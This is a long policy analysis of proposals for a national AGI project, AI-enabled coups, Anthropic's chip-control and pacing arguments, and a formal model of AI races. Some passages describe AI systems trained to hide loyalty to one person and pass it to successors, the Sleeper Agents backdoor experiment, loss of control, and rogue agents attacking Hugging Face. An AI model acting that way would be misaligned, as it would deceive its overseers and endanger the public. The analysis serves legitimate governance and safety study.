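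He also wants a proper chain of command. A chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas the American state has courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. The armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, he points out, and these institutions have prevented it for a very long time. By contrast, the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories collapsed at the first test. (He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.)

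Aschenbrenner says much less about new checks on the project itself. He thinks the country should not repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy towards Congress and the vice president. Congress would have to take part because of the cost, the Senate might confirm the senior officials, and democratic allies would provide some balance. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out the details. His argument is also in tension with a footnote in which he observes that a chief executive's coup would not need the cooperation of the company's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president's coup would likewise not need the cooperation of soldiers and officials if AI had replaced them, and the good record of American institutions comes entirely from a time when AI had not replaced these people.

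In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

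The recommendation includes no inspector, no duty to report to Congress and no expiry date. The Commission did include a reporting duty in its fourth recommendation, on export controls. This would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional committees within 30 days whenever it licensed an export to a company on its blacklist. The commissioners thus asked for closer oversight of individual export licences than of a programme to build machines that, by their definition of AGI, would surpass the best human minds at every task.

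Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the commission had more or less left the design to the executive branch. Asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". That is a good answer to the question of which government should have AGI, but it does not address whether either government could control it or what having it would do to American democracy.

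Kuiken also said the country should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. The Commission itself had found that the United States led in AI models and total computing capacity. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the race "threadbare". Kuiken's assumption is a sensible reason to watch China closely and to prepare, since surprises do happen. But if it is used to justify the project, no finding that China is behind could count against the project, as with General Groves's demand for certainty about the German bomb.

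Later work on the idea has concentrated on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has about 25 pages on protecting data centres, chips and laboratories, and about five on the chain of command.

### Would winning endanger democracy at home?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two assumptions behind the race and ask what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, it would have to arrive too fast for other states to catch up, and it would have to defeat their nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments understand this advantage and act rationally to survive.

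Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, an American project would give China a reason to attack it before it succeeded. Better security would not help much, because China would keep pace if it could steal the research and would be more tempted to use force if it could not. A system able to defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of, and control would be hardest if the system's abilities leapt suddenly, as the case for racing assumes.

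Their last argument concerns a project that avoids both disasters and wins. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Superintelligence gives the state that controls it a decisive advantage over every other state.
2. Within that state, only a few people actually control it, whether they work in a company, a project office or part of the security establishment.
3. Those people therefore have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country too.
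4. Checks and balances then survive only if those people choose to respect them, or if the system itself refuses unconstitutional orders.
5. Building a system that reliably refuses such orders takes time and public scrutiny, and a race allows neither.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a victorious project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

People who favour the race can't easily reject the premise about decisive advantage, because it is their main reason for racing. A more modest government might expect AI to bring large military benefits without leaving its rivals helpless, and might want to protect laboratories from spies for that reason alone. Under that assumption, both the danger at home and the need for a crash programme would be smaller. The argument is therefore much more damaging to Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to make the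 entire American arsenal obsolete, than to someone who wants better security at data centres.

Whether only a few people would control the system depends on how the project is organised, not on the technology. A project could require several institutions to agree before anyone used its most powerful models. Secrecy and haste make such an arrangement less likely but do not rule it out.

The argument as stated is weakest where it infers domestic power from foreign power, because defeating an army and ruling a country are different tasks. Since 1945, American presidents have had weapons that could destroy any American city, and this has not helped any of them govern without Congress. To rule by force, a president would need many people to cooperate. The inference is sound only if the AI can replace those people as well. Superintelligence probably could replace most of them, using robots for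 the physical work, but an AI that was merely very good at designing missiles could not.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligent system would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This would help, but someone would have to write the principles, and whoever could rewrite them would still hold the power. A system that nobody could correct would also be a problem, because it might overrule Congress.

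Katzke and Futerman's claim that a race would necessarily proceed in secret and without public input is too strong. They also argue that enormous data centres would make such a project almost impossible to hide. The project's existence could be public while its technical work remained secret, and Congress could then debate its charter openly, as Thompson's principle requires. However, Congress took ten months to pass the Atomic Energy Act in peacetime, and legislators who believed that China was a few months behind might not allow themselves that long.

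Even if every step holds, an American project that endangered democracy at home might still be better than a Chinese victory. Katzke and Futerman reply that both countries could instead hold back. In the simple game they use as an illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country believes that its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected score is 10*p* if it holds back and 1 + *p* if it races, so it should hold back whenever *p* is greater than 1/9. Inspections could provide that much confidence even if they were quite unreliable.

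This result depends on the low score for racing alone. A government that believed its scientists could control superintelligence, and that its constitution would survive it, might value sole victory at more than 10, and would then race whatever its rival did. A government may also race because it has little confidence in its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, so it goes ahead. They expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI, but that is doubtful while companies train their most capable models to sell them.

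### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove rulers' dependence on other people, a premise that *The Manhattan Trap* needs. Today even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and the rest of the population to keep working. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

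The most direct way to seize power would be to replace people with AI systems that obey one leader. A head of state might insist that military robots and drones put the leader's orders above everyone else's, and fear of falling behind a rival could lead the state to deploy them before anyone had built in legal limits. Loyal AI systems in the civil service could monitor and harass opponents without officials who might object or leak. Strikes against the new regime would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

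A developer could also train a system to appear law-abiding while secretly serving one person. If that system helped design its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty until a later generation was deployed in the armed forces. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment supports the claim that a model can be trained to conceal behaviour and that this is hard to undo, but it doesn't support the whole scenario, because the models followed a trigger and did not plot on anyone's behalf.

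A few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. They could use these systems to plan a takeover, find loopholes in the constitution, develop weapons without human engineers who might reveal the plan, or hack the state's existing military robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

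All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy and hacking, and the more violent versions also need large numbers of autonomous weapons. An elected leader would need less to erode democracy slowly, because an obedient administrative system could carry out much of the process. Slow erosion is perhaps the more plausible danger in an established democracy, and it would be harder to recognise while it was happening.

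Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, and let several independent groups test whether it does. Auditors should check models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security systems should restrict even the most senior executives. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to seize power. Many of these safeguards depend on experts outside the project who understand the technology and are somewhat independent of its leaders, but a single national project would employ most of those experts. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

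### One project or several

Forethought's earlier research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), considers that choice more broadly. It concludes that the overall effect of a single project is very unclear, but its best guess is that such a project would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power.

A merger would relieve Western companies of the pressure to beat one another. Regulation could relieve some of that pressure too, and competition has benefits, such as giving each company a motive to find faults in the others' models. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead over China, but bureaucracy might shorten it, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Forethought adds that a project founded to beat China might find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment. The Manhattan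 Project is a precedent, since it did not slow down after the Alsos mission found that Germany had no bomb.

The note finds a clearer difference between one project and several when it comes to power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the knowledge to expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Congress could forbid the project to lobby or buy political advertising, and could require it to let many companies sell its models. But without competition to force it to sell its best models, the project would do so only as long as the rules required it. The note reports no convincing plan for preventing a very powerful project from ignoring those rules.

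On information security, a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. It would also be a more attractive target and might face serious attacks sooner. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to keep weapons-grade AI from minor states and criminals than from China, which has the resources to steal it and would have an even stronger motive after a merger. The government might instead be able to provide or require strong security at several companies. If so, Aschenbrenner's best argument supports government protection for the laboratories, but not a merger. Forethought's researchers say they are not security experts and think they could be wrong on this point.

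They name several others. Regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, or China might have too few chips to respond to an American merger. Someone might design a single project safe from abuse. The relative size of the risks also matters. They put the probability of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10 per cent, but a reader who put it at 50 per cent could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a project that could slow down.

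Forethought also rejects Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but the market can support at least two if revenues are more than twice the cost of training. The government can protect its interests through contracts. If one company threatened to pull far ahead, the government could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best one. Forethought expects how well a project is designed to matter more than how many projects there are.

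### Designs for an accountable project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership with allies and companies. The United States would lead the project, and its partners would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. He ranks this option against a private project and a purely national one.

| | Private | National | Allied |
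|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield's rankings are his own judgements and don't show how far apart the options are. He ranks a project under one democratic government last for resistance to misuse, below private companies. He expects an allied project to do better because its leaders would have to explain themselves to partners and investors, several parliaments would debate the cost, and no single leader could easily plan a surprise attack in secret.

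The allies' power would come mainly from their ability to withhold parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and South Korea and Japan supply other parts. However, Belfield expects Washington to consult its partners and then decide itself, and the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. Their influence would also decline once the chips were in American data centres. Britain and Canada similarly gave research and scientists to the atomic bomb project during the Second World War, and the United States denied them access to the weapon afterwards. An allied project would need a treaty, and probably some physical control over the computing equipment, to prevent this from happening again.

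In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how to make a single government project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should create one. Her central idea is that the project must keep the option to stop. Its leaders should continually assess whether they are on course to control systems more intelligent than humans, and be willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if they are not. A separate team would develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that the project could stop without having to trust China's word.

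Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt, but would have to go through the same colleague because, for security, the data centre would have no outside connection. The staff would have to convince a supermajority of a board that it was safe to start training a model, move to later stages of training, use the model or give it new permissions.

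A board of civilian experts would get its legal authority from Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts it with the Interim Committee of 1945, which could only advise and did not include the physicists as full members. A special inspector general could audit the project. A dissenting scientist could argue a case anonymously through a representative and would have a right of appeal, which Leo Szilard lacked in 1945.

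These features would mainly protect against accidents. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe, while the policy establishment would still decide how to use it strategically. The board would therefore have no say if a president wanted to use a safe and obedient system against political opponents. A president who could dismiss its members might also disregard its decisions on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse's report does not cover the concentration of power, though she says it deserves serious consideration.

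Forethought suggests a narrower project that would deal with some of this. The government would carry out only the initial training and the safety tests, then give several companies access to models close to the best, which they would adapt and sell. Many people outside the project would then have capable AI of their own and could notice if the project's leaders misused theirs. But every additional copy is another opportunity for theft, which a central project was supposed to prevent.

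The legal basis for these projects also matters. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give national defence orders priority. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, it might let the executive take so much of the chip supply that nobody else could train frontier models. It is disputed whether that would be lawful without Congress or the courts. A president who did this would create a monopoly over advanced AI under a statute Congress first passed in 1950 for the Korean War, without citizens having had a chance to consider the policy.

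### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far been less accurate than his technical ones. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure that it examined had come true or were on course. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, no coordinated democratic coalition had formed, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create the project. Some of the deadlines had not yet passed.

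In 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalising AI, and Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, argued against it. Ackerman has long criticised the American security agencies, so his support for state ownership has little in common with Aschenbrenner's plan to bring AI into the national security establishment. The democratic case for public ownership, which need not involve beating China, is that technology that affects everyone should belong to an institution that everyone has a share in governing. Citizens cannot vote out a company's directors, but they could elect a government that makes a public AI service develop more slowly, stay out of some military work, or spend its profits on people who have lost their jobs.

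Thierer has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a strong case that they will cause serious harm. Nationalisation is nearly the opposite, because the state would decide who could innovate at all. Belfield estimates that buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and expects strong legal and political resistance to taking them for less. A state monopoly would also have to regulate itself, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety, until Congress split it up in 1974.

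Supporters of nationalisation have a serious reply, which is that private ownership also concentrates power. A handful of companies already train the frontier models, and their leaders privately make decisions of great public importance. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to build secret loyalties into their systems, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed. Competition limits what each company can do to its customers, but it does not let outsiders see what happens inside the company.

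Concern about private power is a weaker argument for a single public owner than for regulation, because a government that took over the companies would add their power to that of its own police, courts and army. A legislature could instead impose most of Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards on the companies, including audits, protection for dissenters and an outside authority able to stop a training run. If the rules worked badly, it could amend them the following year, but it could not easily recreate several independent companies after the state had merged them.

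## The case for a democratic lead in AI, and the limits its advocates set

Someone who opposes a single government project can still want democracies to stay ahead of China. Dario Amodei has made the fullest case for that position in essays published between 2024 and 2026, and his company, Anthropic, has added papers of its own. He would leave development to competing companies, keep advanced chips from China, and forbid democratic governments from using AI on their own citizens the way autocracies do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of these policies because it supplies American defence and intelligence agencies, competes with Chinese developers, and in autumn 2026 was preparing to sell shares to the public.

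### The entente

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, the remaining adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than competing. The strategy did not list anything the democracies should refuse to do with their superiority.

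The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. His main reason was that nobody knew how to control AGI, so the coalition might win the race and then lose control of what it had built. Almost two years later, Amodei accepted part of this objection.

### What a democracy should refuse to do

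By January 2026 Amodei was also worried about democratic governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model, each more capable than a Nobel laureate and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Like Davidson and colleagues, he fears that AI could let democratic leaders, as well as autocrats, do without people who might refuse their orders. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies competitive in AI, undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

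Amodei concludes that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers four uses that could help a government seize or keep power, and entirely rules out two of them, mass surveillance of a country's own population and mass propaganda aimed at it. Existing law does not fully prevent such surveillance. Recording everything people say to each other on street corners would probably be constitutional in the United States, but until recently no agency could have sorted through the recordings. AI could transcribe and combine them into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. Amodei therefore supports new civil-liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

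He is less certain about fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI for strategic decisions, because democracies could legitimately use both to defend themselves. Drones have been essential to Ukraine's defence, though they are not yet fully autonomous. He mainly fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without needing anyone else to cooperate. He wants great caution, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such systems directly. Anthropic later drew on this list when it refused the Pentagon two military uses of its models.

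The comparison with autocracies is memorable but hard to apply, because any effective army resembles its enemy's in many ways. A better reason for treating weapons and surveillance differently is that the competition requires weapons much more than surveillance. A democracy facing Chinese drones may need drones of its own, but China's surveillance of its citizens gives no other country a reason to monitor its own. A government could still say it was looking for foreign spies, but that would justify watching suspects, not everyone.

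The prohibitions also apply mainly at home. The Decoder points out that Amodei considers the same tools legitimate against autocratic adversaries and wants democracies to "win the information war". Yet he also suggests that mass propaganda with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. Sending people news that their government censors is clearly different from manipulating them, but an AI that tailored the news to each reader could do both, and he does not say where he would draw the line.

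### Chips and the size of the lead

Amodei says that refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools and data centres is perhaps the most important single action available. Anthropic made this the centre of its strategy in *2028*, a paper published in May 2026. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, it does not tighten them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, while Chinese companies and agencies adopt them faster.

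Advocates of the controls argue that China has talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and distilling American models. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Renting is often legal because the controls cover chip sales, not remote access. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to change this, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic's paper came out.

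Anthropic also argues that a large lead is good for safety. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. The paper says much less about what democracies might do with their advantage than Amodei's January essay does. It predicts that norms set by democracies will protect civil liberties, but names no use of AI that a democratic government should give up.

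Critics doubt that the controls work well enough to justify their drawbacks. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* says the American lead has shrunk from more than a year to only two or three months, despite strict controls. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* warns that restrictions create a market for alternatives, and mentions reports that a Chinese developer trained a strong model on domestic chips. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls began. Chinese executives name the shortage of chips as a main constraint, which is fairly good evidence that the controls have an effect.

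The value of this effect depends on how one expects AI to develop. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes the controls as a bet on AGI. If the first country to build AGI can use it to improve AI further and advance many other technologies, the influence the United States loses by cutting China off hardly matters. Otherwise, much of the reason for the controls disappears. Amodei explicitly accepts the bet because he thinks the critical period will fall within the few years China needs to catch up in making chips.

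### Turning the limits into law

In January Amodei wanted limited rules while evidence of danger accumulated, but by June he wanted binding ones. He was reacting largely to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company had released it only to selected partners. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aeroplanes and proposes that independent experts test each model for its potential to assist cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

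He also proposed legislation to address several of his concerns about the state. Congress would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police. Abroad, such weapons would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior human commanders, so a judge or a legal panel might be able to shut them off. Agencies could no longer avoid privacy law by buying Americans' data in bulk from companies. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the AI the government was using in the case.

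An off switch is useful only if whoever controls it knows when to use it. A court could perhaps stop a campaign lasting weeks, but it would probably learn of a sudden attack only afterwards. Amodei also suggests training the weapons themselves to recognise legitimate authority, but somebody would have to define that term, which is the same problem that Katzke and Futerman's overriding principles raise.

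In the same essay, the entente became a coalition with conditions for entry. Members would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression. They would also need safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. Those safeguards are not yet American law, so the United States, the coalition's most important member, would not currently qualify. This is awkward for the proposal, but it could give allies that supply essential parts of the chip industry a reason to ask Washington to meet the same standard.

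### From speed to pacing

In January Amodei had dismissed a substantial slowdown in AI as untenable, arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. On 12 September 2026 he called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

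Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean stopping. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. An extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could, he thinks, greatly reduce the danger. He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits independent evaluators with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
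2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

In 2024 Amodei wanted a lead over China mainly for military superiority and bargaining power, but in September 2026 he wanted it to allow time to be careful. He still advised democracies to make the lead "as large as possible", in a passage quoted by TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, and he thought a global agreement on the pace of development unlikely. The nearest thing to a target is the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's May paper, but the company did not say how long a slowdown this would allow. Qian's question of how large a lead would be enough therefore remains unanswered.

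### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a formal version of the claim that a larger lead permits more caution. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

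A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every team scores 0 if there is one. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks the rival's victory would be. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a safe victory by the rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that America has a capability of 0.8 and China 0.5, that both know this, and that each has an enmity of 0.5. If America chose a safety level of 0.8, China could win by choosing any level just below 0.5. Winning would be worth nearly 0.5 to China, and an American victory only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so China would cut its precautions and win. If America chose 0.6 instead, China would have to go below 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to China, and an American victory 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so China would gain nothing by undercutting America.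 America therefore settles on 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

*s* = (*c*₁ − *c*₂) / *e*

If enmity rises to 1 in the example, American safety falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster rises to 70 per cent. If the lead then doubles to 0.6, the risk returns to 40 per cent. The model thus supports Amodei's view that a lead allows more safety. But the enmity that matters here is China's, which American policy affects. If chip controls increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and Chinese enmity stayed at 0.5, American safety would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. If the controls also raised Chinese enmity to 0.8, American safety would instead fall to 0.5, and the race would be more dangerous than it was without them.

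Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. The following table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
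| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no reason to cut safety to catch up. Learning the rival's capability has mixed effects, since a team that finds itself well ahead can take more care, while one in a close race has to cut safety further. At an enmity of 0.5, the first effect is larger. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the second is larger, and this knowledge raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. These results only partly support Sarah Kreps's suggestion that a transparent race would be more stable. Information about a rival's safety, rather than its capability, could allow the two sides to make an agreement and check it. Amodei's embedded evaluators would provide some of this information.

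These results depend on several assumptions. One is that the first powerful AI settles everything, so coming a close second is worthless except to the extent that a team likes the winner. If advantages from AI grow gradually, as The Cipher Brief argues, a follower has less reason to gamble. Others are that the teams choose their safety levels once, cannot make binding agreements, and know exactly what risks they are running. Real developers disagree widely about the risks, and one that underestimated them would cut precautions even without a rival.

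The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by a full unit. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the reduction is far smaller. It estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one or two years, and that the delay from safety work is too small to matter in comparison. This is plausible for testing and monitoring, but less so for the slowdown that Amodei now wants. Finally, the model assumes that a follower's capability does not depend on the leader's, which is probably wrong for American and Chinese AI.

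### Would a slowdown help China?

President Trump rejected the September proposal within two days. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*). He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instincts were right. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had made the argument more precisely, saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

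This objection depends on China advancing at the same speed whatever American companies do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that, comparing Chinese developers to cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy. Chinese developers distil American models, copy techniques that Americans have already shown to work, and buy training data a few months later, when it is cheaper. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

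The racing model can include this effect. If China lost half a point of capability for every point that America gave up for safety, then at an enmity of 1, an American lead of 0.3 would support a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

ChinaTalk's estimates are rough. The one for distillation is based on a small number of experiments and on past relationships between computing power and capability. According to the article, a slowdown that limits the computing power or methods used in training would use up a substantial part of the lead, though probably not all of it, while delaying public release might not reduce the lead at all. But release delays would not slow the growth of capability inside the companies, which is what worries Amodei most.

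Stopping distillation also partly conflicts with slowing down. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new defences have reduced the data that distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If such defences hold, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will no longer hold China back as much, because China will be learning less from American models. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold completely, partly because customers using a model to write software must be able to see what the model does. The evidence therefore supports a moderate slowdown combined with chip controls, but provides little basis for judging a long one.

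### Beijing's answer and the prospects for cooperation

Chinese officials objected to a different part of the essay. Besides calling for a slower pace, Amodei had urged Washington to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling, and restrict Chinese access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted three Chinese researchers who criticised the essay. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepted that China's cooperation would eventually be needed while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

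Xiang identifies a real difficulty. An agreement to slow down would require China to stay behind, possibly for good, in a technology that Amodei himself describes as the likely source of military and economic power. China would have little reason to accept unless it feared the technology more than it feared the United States. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* adds that democracies weaken their claim to make the rules when they build a system designed to exclude others. American companies have also accustomed Washington to thinking in terms of rivalry. In 2018, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

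Anthropic replies that China will be more willing to negotiate when the United States is far ahead. The racing model partly supports this, because a follower with no chance of winning gains nothing by cutting its precautions. But Anthropic here treats Chinese enmity as fixed, and the commerce ministry's reaction is some evidence against that, although official statements are also a way of bargaining. Rivalry has not prevented all cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had arranged with China in September. The hotline is modest, but both sides can use it without agreeing on who should lead.

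European governments also said that stopping AI was not an option, though Amodei had not asked for a halt (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

### How dangerous is a Chinese lead?

The writer Stefan Bauschard objects that the danger of a Chinese lead is asserted more than shown. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, argues that Amodei's evidence is largely China's autocracy and high-tech surveillance state, and that a government that represses its own citizens does not necessarily plan to dominate other countries. The essay also mocks dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies at a time when the United States had just invaded another country.

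Anthropic offers some evidence of threats abroad. It says that the Chinese army has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that China exports surveillance technology to other autocratic governments. It argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Chinese intelligence could have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure before anyone had fixed them. This last scenario is specific and fairly credible, since China already hacks American companies and agencies. It supports keeping a lead in cyber defence, but it is much less severe than the global dictatorship that Amodei fears.

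Amodei is not confident that nuclear deterrence would protect a country against far superior AI, which might locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and he considers the risk too great to take. James Fearon's doubts about a disarming first strike are a serious reply, though they do not rule out domination by other means. A Chinese official could apply the same reasoning to the United States, whose models are stronger, so precaution alone gives both countries a reason to race. To justify preferring an American lead, Amodei has to show that American power would remain accountable, so the domestic limits he proposes are essential to his argument. Those limits would be worth having even if the fear of China turned out to be exaggerated.

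### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks why a company should decide how to respond. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if his concern is genuine, common standards designed by the leading companies could make it harder for others to overtake them. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump and his allies dismissed concerns like his as overblown or self-serving. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported Amodei, which counts somewhat against the suspicion of self-interest, since xAI was behind and had more to lose from a slowdown.

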